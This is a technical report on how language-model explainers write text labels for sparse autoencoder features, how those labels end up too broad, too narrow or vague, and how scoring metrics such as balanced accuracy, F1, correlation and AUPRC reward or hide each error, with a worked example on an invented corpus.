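# Broad and narrow text labels for learned features, and how scoring methods favour one over the other

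## Features, labels and the two ways a label can be wrong

Feature labelling is part of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A language model holds its working state as long lists of numbers. Researchers can break these lists into components called features, many of which track something a person can recognise, such as feminine pronouns or four-digit years. A label is a short phrase that describes what a feature tracks, and another language model usually writes it. One example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) is "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". One large model can yield millions of features, far more than people could inspect by hand, so for most features the label is all that anyone will read.

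### From activations to a label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and many more in current models. Labelling each position in the list, or "neuron", on its own works badly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that this is because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

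A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that re-describes the list in more readable parts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines. For an activation list $x$,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with every negative entry set to zero. The second computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$, from $z$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to reduce $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in $z$. The penalty pushes most entries to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues instead drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Their biggest SAE, trained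 on GPT-4, has 16 million entries in $z$. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues study, fewer than 60 entries are non-zero at a time.

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, a single number that is zero on nearly all text and positive on the rest. The SAE's training does not give it a meaning. To label entry 6,680, for example, someone has to look at the places where it was positive and work out what they have in common.

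In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and most later pipelines follow their outline. Paulo and colleagues run theirs in three steps. First, they pass 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and store the activations. Second, for each feature, they show a language model, the explainer, 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern. Third, they give another language model, the scorer, the label and a set of passages without the activations, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active. Depending on the method, the scorer predicts a value for every token (simulation), picks out whole passages (detection) or judges whether the marked words in a passage are the right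 ones (fuzzing). They estimate that writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

Labels of this kind describe the input text on which a feature is active, not the feature's effect on the model's output. The effect can be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the passages on which it is active. They label such effects separately, and the rest of this report covers only input labels.

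### The label as a classifier

A label divides text into what it matches and what it doesn't. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the open-source research group where much of the pipeline above was developed, proposed treating a label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already given a strict version of this idea, in which a label is correct if the unit activates on all the text the label picks out and on no other text.

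Each passage then falls into one of four boxes:

- true positive (TP): the label matches and the feature is active;
- false positive (FP): the label matches but the feature is inactive;
- false negative (FN): the label doesn't match but the feature is active;
- true negative (TN): the label doesn't match and the feature is inactive.

Two ratios summarise the errors.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

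A label's precision is the share of the text it matches on which the feature is active. Its recall is the share of the activating text that the label matches.

Treating activity as yes or no discards its strength. Paulo and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that, because the feature is zero almost everywhere, a predictor that only gets "active or not" right and guesses the average strength whenever it expects activity should capture most of the variation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give some evidence against the simplification in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They compared 18 ways of scoring labels on units whose true meaning they knew, and the methods that kept the strengths did somewhat better than those that didn't. Yes or no is still enough for defining the errors, but it means that the many passages with weak and less typical activations each count as much towards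 recall as a passage with a strong one.

The running example is a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues describe it and credit it to Bills and colleagues. A label that covered every instance of "stop" still got a high score. EleutherAI's post gives the same example, with "won't" in place of "can't", and adds the opposite mistake, a label that covers "stop" only after "don't". The broad label is "the word *stop*", the narrow one is "*stop* after *don't*", and the correct one is "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*".

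Neither source gives counts, so this example uses an invented corpus of 1,000,000 passages, with the feature active on 100 of them. The word "stop" occurs in 2,000 passages, including all of those 100. Of the 100, 60 contain "don't stop" and the other 40 contain "can't stop", and neither phrase occurs anywhere else. The feature is active on 0.01% of passages, which is consistent with Paulo and colleagues' report that most features are active on less than 0.1% of their data.

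| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" (broad) | 100 | 1,900 | 0 | 998,000 | 0.05 | 1 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 999,900 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 999,900 | 1 | 1 |

The broad label matches every activation, but nineteen of every twenty matches are false. The narrow label has no false matches and misses two in five activations.

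Some papers swap precision and recall. The definitions above treat the label as the prediction and the feature's activity as the truth, but one can also treat the feature as the prediction and measure how well it detects a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. Switching from one to the other turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, but leaves true positives and true negatives unchanged. The broad label in the example has precision 0.05 and recall 1, so the feature, treated as a detector of the word "stop", has precision 1 and recall 0.05.

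*A is for Absorption* (2024), which tests how well SAE features detect the first letter of a word, uses this second convention. So does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores each SAE unit as a classifier for a known feature planted in synthetic data. *A is for Absorption* reports that SAEs with few active units at a time learn units with high precision and low recall, which means a label such as "words starting with S" would be too broad for those units.

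The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" are also used inconsistently. Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean a label's recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it to mean the probability that a feature activates on text resembling the text that already activates it. Like precision as defined above, this measures how often the feature activates on a given kind of text. According to a forum post titled *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic uses "specificity" to mean the probability that the concept is relevant given that the feature is active, which is recall. Readers can identify the measure by its denominator, since a ratio taken over the text on which the feature is active is recall, whatever the paper calls it.

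If a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only some harmful requests, the label may be too broad, or the SAE may have learned a patchy feature that no phrase describes better. Tian and colleagues point out that a test that relies on a written label cannot easily distinguish these cases. Sometimes the patchiness has a known cause. For example, a mathematics feature can fail to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates on those passages instead. "Mathematics" is then a broad label in the strict sense. An explainer would have trouble finding the accurate label, "mathematics except algebra", because the passages it is shown contain no algebra and give it no reason to mention an exception. This report takes each feature as it is, including any odd gaps, and asks whether the label fits it.

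### Broad, narrow and vague

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two errors with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three. The label "pet" has precision 1 and recall 1. "Animal" also has recall 1, but its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" and "cat" both have precision 1, but their recall is 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. In general, a label is too broad when it covers other text as well as the activating text, and too narrow when it covers only part of the activating text.

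They argue that most mistakes found in practice come from labels that are too broad or too narrow. If a unit is active only on flying birds, the label "bird" is too broad because it leaves out a condition on the context. The label for the "stop" feature has the same problem, with "don't" or "can't" as the missing condition. If a unit is active on several unrelated things and the label names only one, the label is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, for a feature that is also active on "buff" and on the television character Buffy.

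A label can be wrong in both ways at once. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's label "days of the week" for a GPT-2 XL neuron and found the neuron active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Across 300 neurons whose labels had all scored well under the original method, average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so neither error was rare. The labels date from 2023, and SAE features are generally easier to label than neurons, so these figures should not be applied directly to SAE features.

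Vagueness is a different fault, in which a label's wording leaves open which text it matches. A vague label has no definite precision or recall until someone settles on a reading. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether a question mark counts. They find "related to" in more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Even "between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

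The label "the word *stop*, specifically in *don't stop* and *can't stop*" can be read in two ways. On the invented corpus, a scorer that treats "specifically" as a restriction matches 100 passages, for a precision of 1, while one that treats it as an illustration matches 2,000, for a precision of 0.05. Recall is 1 either way. By contrast, the label "the word *stop*" is not vague, but it is wrong about 1,900 passages.

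The literature often fails to distinguish vagueness from breadth. Paulo and colleagues call the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" too vague about context, but much of the problem is that it fits a large share of all English sentences. EleutherAI's post uses "vague" for labels that an explainer has padded with extraneous detail after being asked to reason at length. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a judging model to give its lowest mark to an "unusably broad label" and, a few lines later, to be conservative about vague ones such as "things" or "terms". The label "things" is clear enough, but it has low precision because it matches nearly everything.

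It is useful to distinguish vague labels from those that are too broad or too narrow, because they need different repairs. A broad label needs a further condition, while a narrow one needs an alternative added or a condition removed, and both repairs require looking at where the feature is active. Repairing a vague label requires deciding what its words mean. Rewording it more crisply may just produce a clear label that is too broad.

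### What the errors cost a reader

People use labels to find features and to interpret them. Huang and colleagues write that wrong labels would harm uses such as safety assessment, bias detection and model editing. Paulo and colleagues add steering, which means changing a model's output by turning a feature up or down.

A researcher who searches a library of labels for "can't stop" will not find the example feature under its narrow label, even though it is the feature they want. A search for "stop" will find it under the broad label. But if the researcher then uses the feature to collect the passages where the model has read the word "stop", it returns only 100 out of 2,000, with no sign that any are missing.

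When someone uses features to interpret a model's behaviour, a label with low recall misdescribes some of the passages where the feature is active. The narrow label is false of the passage in 40 of the 100 activations. The reader would notice the error if the label named a word like "don't", but more abstract labels are harder to check. If a feature covers many kinds of wrongdoing but is labelled "requests for help with hacking", the reader might well believe that the model had detected hacking where there was none.

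Low precision misleads readers when the feature is inactive, because they take an activation of zero to mean that the labelled thing is absent. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "harmful requests" feature. If that label were as broad as "the word *stop*" is in the invented corpus, a monitor built on the feature would stay at zero for 95% of harmful requests. Inspecting the requests that did trigger the monitor would not reveal the problem, because they would all fit the label.

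## How the examples shown to the explainer make labels broad or narrow

The explainer writes a label from a few dozen passages and can't run the model on new text to check it, so the choice of passages largely determines the label's errors. If the passages leave out one of a feature's triggers, the label will probably leave it out too and be narrow. The label is broad when the explainer can't find what the passages have in common, because it then tends to write a description that fits all of them but also most other English text.

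### From stored activations to a prompt

A label can't include a trigger that doesn't occur in the text used to collect activations, and some features never activate on that text at all. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens, in chunks of 256. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never activated on those tokens, and 30% activated 200 times or fewer. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

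The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of only 32 tokens each, which is a sentence or two. If a feature depends on text further back than that, the passages won't contain it, so the explainer can't include that condition in the label. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on such features and leave them for later work.

Listing the activation strengths after each passage makes little difference. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection with the strengths listed, and 0.75 and 0.73 without them. Both scores are accuracies on a test where guessing gets about 0.5. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for evaluating labels, also found only a slight advantage from listing the strengths.

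Under the instructions, the explainer should write a concise description that summarises patterns and doesn't dwell on individual tokens. It need not mention uninformative examples, and it must not list possible interpretations. These instructions keep labels readable. They also give the explainer a reason to drop a trigger that appears in only two passages, or to replace three specific words with a category that contains hundreds.

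The prompt contains no passages on which the feature is inactive. The only negative evidence is the unmarked tokens around the marked ones, so the explainer has to guess which shared properties matter. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". That label fits every passage containing the expression, and none of those passages show that the feature is inactive on leather belts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar mistake, in which a baseline method described a feature active on the word "Hates" in film titles as third-person singular verbs. Errors like these can happen however one picks the activating passages.

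### Strongest passages or the whole range

The two main ways to pick passages for the explainer are to take those with the strongest activations and to sample from the feature's whole activation range.

Suppose that, in the invented corpus for the "stop" feature, the 60 passages with "don't stop" all activate the feature more strongly than the 40 with "can't stop". If the prompt shows the 40 strongest passages, they all contain "don't", and the narrow label "*stop* after *don't*" fits every example. A random 40 of the 100 would include about 16 with "can't", enough for the explainer to detect that the feature also activates on "can't stop".

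Real units sometimes separate their triggers by strength in this way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) looked at individual neurons in a Llama model and found that the activations for different concepts formed separate bell-shaped humps with limited overlap. SAE features may mix fewer concepts than neurons do, but for any unit like this, the passages that activate it most strongly would mostly illustrate one concept.

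Paulo and colleagues compared the options on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth (decile) of the activation range. The table gives median scores.

| Passages given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
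| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from passages across the whole activation range score higher on fuzzing and detection, while labels written from the most strongly activating passages score higher on the embedding score. The embedding score uses a small model to turn text into vectors, then measures whether the label's vector is closer to those of activating passages than to those of inactive ones. This works like a search engine with the label as the query, which may be why the score favours the shorter, more specific labels that the strongest passages produce.

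Labels written from the strongest passages were the best at rejecting inactive text, but their accuracy on activating text dropped as the activations weakened, most of all in the lowest activation deciles. Labels written from passages across the whole activation range also lost accuracy in those deciles, but less. Using only the strongest passages therefore raises precision but lowers recall, and much of the lost recall is on weakly activating text.

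Labels written from whole-range examples score better partly because the test also draws evenly from all deciles. EleutherAI had reported the same pattern on GPT-2 in its 2024 post, after trying prompts with the top 10, 20 or 40 passages, samples from the top 200, samples from the whole range, and a half-and-half mixture. It notes that scores should be expected to rise when the explainer's passages match the scorer's. Paulo and colleagues add that scoring only on the strongest activations, which they say is common practice, would hide the weakness of top-passage labels entirely.

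The gaps are also small. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the mean detection score for one small model ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, a wider range than the 0.02 between sampling methods. Paulo and colleagues held the corpus fixed, so their comparison is fair for that corpus, but the gap may not be the same elsewhere.

### A feature for "buffer" and a feature for food

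Paulo and colleagues give one example of each choice going wrong. In the first, the explainer wrote a narrow label for the "buffer" feature from the strongest passages. When it was shown passages from the whole range, it wrote a longer label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The longer label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the shorter one.

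These accuracies put a floor under recall. With equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, as in the paper's standard test,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{recall} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected}).$$

The second term can't exceed 1, so a detection score of 0.74 implies a recall of at least 0.48. Random web text seldom mentions buffers, so the scorer probably rejected nearly all the inactive passages, and recall is probably not far above 0.48. The short label would then miss about half of the feature's activations. The longer label's recall is at least 0.86.

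The second feature is active on descriptions of food, often leftovers. For this feature, the explainer wrote the better label when shown the passages with the strongest activations. That label was about food and eating, serving or storing it, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When shown passages from the whole range of activations, the explainer wrote a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which describes most English sentences. This label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with about 0.51 for a label taken at random from another feature.

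The scores suggest that the food feature's weak activations followed a pattern, which the explainer missed when the clearest cases were mixed with weaker ones. A detection accuracy of 0.89 implies a recall of at least 0.78 on passages drawn evenly from all ten deciles, so the food label must fit most of the weaker passages too. For the "buffer" feature, the strongest passages showed only one of several triggers. The strongest passages alone don't show whether a feature has other triggers. Writing one label from the strongest passages and another from a mix of strong and weak ones, then keeping the higher scorer, would have worked for both features.

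Two features are too few to establish how often either thing happens, and scores for single features are unreliable. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples at random, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on another. A gap as large as 0.89 against 0.54 is probably real, especially when the labels are so different, but a gap of a few points on a single feature is weak evidence of a real difference.

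How much a narrow label loses also depends on whether the feature's weak activations are meaningful. EleutherAI thinks they tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in SAEs with fewer features. If so, a label that ignores them loses some recall without misdescribing the concept. This doesn't justify the short "buffer" label, because "Buffy" is a clearly recognisable trigger. Ignoring weak activations is also a problem for readers who want to know what a particular activation means, because they usually can't choose to look only at strong ones.

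### Top passages that are unlike the rest

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that are active mainly in one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most strongly. A scorer then applied the labels to 50 passages from across the activation deciles and 50 inactive ones. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the passages the explainer was shown, since the labels describe the strongest examples and miss weaker ones.

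This fits the decile results, but the study had no whole-range labels for comparison, and its features are unusual because each had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in its language. It may be hard to cover that much text with a short phrase, whichever passages the explainer gets. The precision figure also comes from a test in which half the passages activate the feature, far above the natural rate for most SAE features.

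The same work includes a feature that the selection method classed as specific to Japanese but that activates strongly on fragments of Bulgarian words. An explainer shown only the passages that activate the feature most strongly might well describe it as responding to Bulgarian. Andrylie and colleagues warn that their labels may be biased towards other languages for this reason. Such a label would be worse than narrow, because it would name something the feature doesn't usually respond to.

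Even a clear pattern in the strongest passages may reveal little about the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were all questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four corpora, the neurons they checked showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

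They also ran the test on random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Annotators agreed there was a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, 80% of those for neurons and 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other. The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which are sparser than BERT neurons. Still, the coherence of a feature's 40 top passages is poor evidence that a label written from them covers the other passages that activate it.

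### More passages, worked examples and reasoning

Giving the explainer more passages helps a little, then stops helping. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 passages to 0.74 with 40, and was 0.73 with 60. Probability partly explains this. If a trigger causes 5% of a feature's activations, a random draw of $n$ passages misses it with probability $0.95^n$, which is 60% for 10 passages, 13% for 40 and 5% for 60. Most of that drop comes by 40 passages. Even then, the trigger would appear in only about two passages on average, and the explainer may treat those as uninformative examples, which it is allowed to ignore.

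Extra passages improve recall less when they all come from the feature's strongest activations. For a feature with 10,000 activations, going from the 5 strongest passages to the 50 strongest shows the explainer the top 0.5% instead of the top 0.05%. Puri and colleagues made this change for SAE features and found small gains. Their clarity score, which measures whether text written to fit the label activates the feature more than ordinary text does, rose from 0.56 to 0.60. Adding worked examples of good labelling to the prompt helped more, raising clarity from 0.53 with no examples to 0.61 with 20. Clarity mostly penalises broad labels, so the worked examples may have helped the explainer to be specific.

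Chain-of-thought prompting asks the explainer to reason in writing before giving a label. In EleutherAI's version, the explainer lists notable tokens, looks for what the passages share and then writes the label. The 2024 post reports that this made labels vaguer because the explainer focused on irrelevant details. Paulo and colleagues later measured almost no change in fuzzing (median 0.76 either way) or detection (0.73 instead of 0.74), but the embedding score fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They dropped the technique because it made labelling much slower.

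These findings can both be right, because a label can include irrelevant detail and still let a scorer tell activating passages from random ones. A worked example in the prompt that Paulo and colleagues used shows how the detail gets in. It has three passages with idioms such as "over the moon". The reasoning starts with common idioms and, after a check for anything missed, adds that the passages all convey positive sentiment. The final label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Three passages can't establish whether the sentiment matters, and if it doesn't, the extra condition has made a correct label too narrow. Both sets of experiments relied mainly on 70-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024, so the effect could differ with current explainers.

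### One short phrase for several triggers

Some features respond to several different things, and choosing better passages won't reduce these to one idea. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) examines a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning. The neuron responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles before certain nouns.

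An explainer has three ways to describe such a unit in one phrase. It can name one trigger, in which case the label can have perfect precision but will miss all the activations caused by the others. If three triggers are equally common, recall can't exceed a third. It can name a category that includes all the triggers, but one wide enough for quantities, opinions and indefinite articles covers nearly all English prose. Or it can list the triggers, which gets both precision and recall right but makes the label longer. The winning label for the "buffer" feature was a list of this kind, although the prompt discourages lists.

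PRISM gives each unit five labels instead of one. It gathers up to 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate the unit, sorts them into five clusters by similarity of meaning, and has a language model label each cluster separately. It then scores each label by how well the unit's activations separate text written to fit the label from ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the older single labels. However, choosing the best label after scoring inflates the result, and the average over all five labels was only 0.65.

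On SAE features the advantage disappeared. The best PRISM label scored 0.57 on GPT-2 small, the same as a method that writes one label, and 0.54 on Gemma, where the other method scored 0.58. The five labels for a Gemma feature also tended to be similar, which suggests that these features had fewer unrelated triggers to separate. Lists may therefore justify their length for only a minority of SAE features. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter labels generally more useful and plan to reward brevity in future scores, which would penalise the longer label that won in the "buffer" case.

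## How summary statistics weigh false matches against missed activations

Calling the longer "buffer" label better than the shorter one assumes that the score weighs each kind of error fairly. Such scores all start from two lists with one entry per passage, one recording where the feature is active and the other where the label matches. A formula turns these lists into a single number. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods from 19 studies fit this description, although some use human raters' answers about pictures and others use a language model's predictions of activations on text. For the same pair of labels, one formula can rank the broad label first and another the narrow one.

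### The formulas on the "stop" corpus

Four common scores use only the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Accuracy is the share of passages on which the label and the feature agree. Balanced accuracy averages recall and the true-negative rate, the share of inactive passages that the label leaves out. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages where the label applies and the feature is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

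AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is meant for labels with a graded match, such as a scorer's confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher match value than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. If the match is yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

Pearson correlation can also use the strength of each activation. With $a_i$ for the feature's activation on passage $i$ and $c_i$ for the label's match,

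$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

If both lists contain only zeros and ones, this becomes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a corpus of $n$ passages, where the feature is active on $A$ of them and the label matches $M$,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{n\,TP - A\,M}{\sqrt{A\,M\,(n-A)\,(n-M)}}$$

The table applies these formulas to the invented corpus of 1,000,000 passages. The correct label, "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*", scores 1 in every row.

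| Score | "the word *stop*" (broad) | "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9981 | 0.99996 | narrow |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.80 | broad |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.80 | broad |
| F1 | 0.095 | 0.75 | narrow |
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.60 | narrow |
| Correlation | 0.22 | 0.77 | narrow |

Accuracy is close to useless here. A label that matched nothing would be correct on 999,900 passages and score 0.9999, higher than the broad label. Balanced accuracy and AUROC for the broad label are within 0.001 of those for the correct one, although 95% of the broad label's matches are false.

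The narrow label scores higher on F1 and IoU because its error is smaller than that of the broad label, which covers twenty times as much text as it should. Neither formula inherently favours narrow labels, since swapping precision and recall leaves the result unchanged. A label with precision 0.6 and recall 1 would have the same F1 as the narrow label, 0.75.

### Why rarity hides false matches

Balanced accuracy is the average of a label's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, so an error counts for less in the larger group. With 100 active passages, each missed activation lowers the score by 0.005. With 999,900 inactive passages, each false match lowers it by about 0.0000005, so one missed activation lowers the score as much as 9,999 false matches. The broad label's 1,900 false matches lower the true-negative rate only from 1 to 0.998. A label that matched every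 active passage and 40% of the inactive ones would have a precision of 0.00025 but still score 0.80, the same as the narrow label.

If the feature were active on half of the passages, a missed activation and a false match would count equally. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show how the balance between positives and negatives affects scores. They take a classifier that gets 60% of each group right and apply it first to 10 positives and 10 negatives, then to 5 positives and 15 negatives. Accuracy, recall and the true-negative rate are 0.6 both times, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, F1 from 0.6 to 0.43 and MCC from 0.2 to 0.17. At the rarity of the "stop" feature, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.00015, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.6.

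Correlation avoids this problem because true negatives almost drop out of it when they are very numerous. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that

$$\lim_{TN\to\infty}\text{MCC}=\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

This accounts for both correlations in the table, since $\sqrt{0.05\times 1}$ is 0.22 and $\sqrt{1\times 0.6}$ is 0.77. Crall found that ecologists already knew the result from comparing where two species live. Extending a survey of meadow flowers to swamps and city streets, where neither of two species grows, shouldn't make their habitats look more alike. Likewise, we would learn nothing new about the two labels from a million more passages without the word "stop". Those passages would push the broad label's balanced accuracy even closer to 1 but leave its correlation at 0.22.

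Statisticians often recommend another score when positives are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It averages precision over the levels of recall that a graded label reaches as the cutoff for a match falls. On the "stop" corpus it gives the broad label 0.05 and the narrow one 0.60. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive the difference between the two areas. AUROC is 1 minus the average false-positive rate (the share of inactive passages that the label matches). AUPRC first divides that rate by the share of all passages that the label matches at the same cutoff. The broad label's false-positive rate is only 0.0019, but the label matches only 0.002 of the corpus, so the ratio is 0.95 and the AUPRC is 0.05.

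McDermott and colleagues nevertheless reject the common advice that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes do more harm in use, and that AUPRC may be a poor choice when missed positives are especially harmful. This can apply to a researcher who wants to catch every possible trigger of a feature and plans to check each one by hand. That researcher can tolerate many false matches, but it would be odd to accept exactly 9,999 of them to avoid one missed activation. Balanced accuracy sets this ratio by the feature's rarity, so it would be 99 for a feature active on 1% of passages. When researchers average balanced accuracy over thousands of features, they apply a different ratio to each one.

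### Deleting half of a concept, or doubling it

Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately corrupted correct labels to test which metrics detect both false matches and missed activations. They started with units whose concept they knew or could estimate, and a list of the inputs that contain that concept.

The missing labels test simulates a label that is too narrow by switching each positive entry in the list to zero with probability one half. The extra labels test simulates a label that is too broad by switching randomly chosen negative entries to positive until the number of positive entries has roughly doubled. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Metrics are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a drop counts only if it exceeds 0.001. A metric passes if its score drops on more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and in simulation.

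The real units came from eight settings:

- output neurons and hidden neurons of two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (two settings);
- output neurons and hidden neurons of a classifier trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes (two settings);
- detectors for 112 visual attributes of birds, such as wing colour, in two models (two settings);
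- the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens (two settings).

The table shows the share of real units on which each of the 18 metrics dropped, averaged over the eight settings. "Inverse" metrics swap the roles of label and feature.

| Metric | Drops when half the labels are missing | Drops when labels are doubled | Error it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
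| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | too broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | too broad |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | too broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | too broad |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | too narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | too narrow |
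| Inverse AUROC | 53% | 100% | too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | too narrow |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | both |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80% | 60% | both |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |

Recall never drops when a label gets broader, because extra matches can't turn a hit into a miss. In the most common kind of human study, raters see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall. The method is popular partly because nobody has to judge the much larger number of inactive inputs.

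Precision, conversely, does not penalise missed activations. Random deletion removes true and false matches in about the same proportion, so precision is as likely to rise slightly as to fall, and it dropped on only about half of the units. Mean activation difference, which is a unit's average activation on matched inputs minus its average on unmatched ones, barely penalises missed activations either. If every activation in the "stop" corpus had strength 1, the correct label would score 1 and the narrow label 0.99996, because the 40 missed activations are averaged over nearly a million unmatched passages. Evaluations on generated text mostly rely on metrics that give missed activations little or no weight.

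Correlation passes on evenly drawn inputs but fails when half of the sample comes from the strongest activations. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, fails even on evenly drawn inputs because it depends mostly on how the inactive inputs happen to be ordered. Two other measures are borderline. Weighted pointwise mutual information, which rewards matches on active inputs and penalises labels that match many inputs overall, passes only with some penalty settings. Inverse AUPRC fails only in simulation, when about half of the inputs activate the unit.

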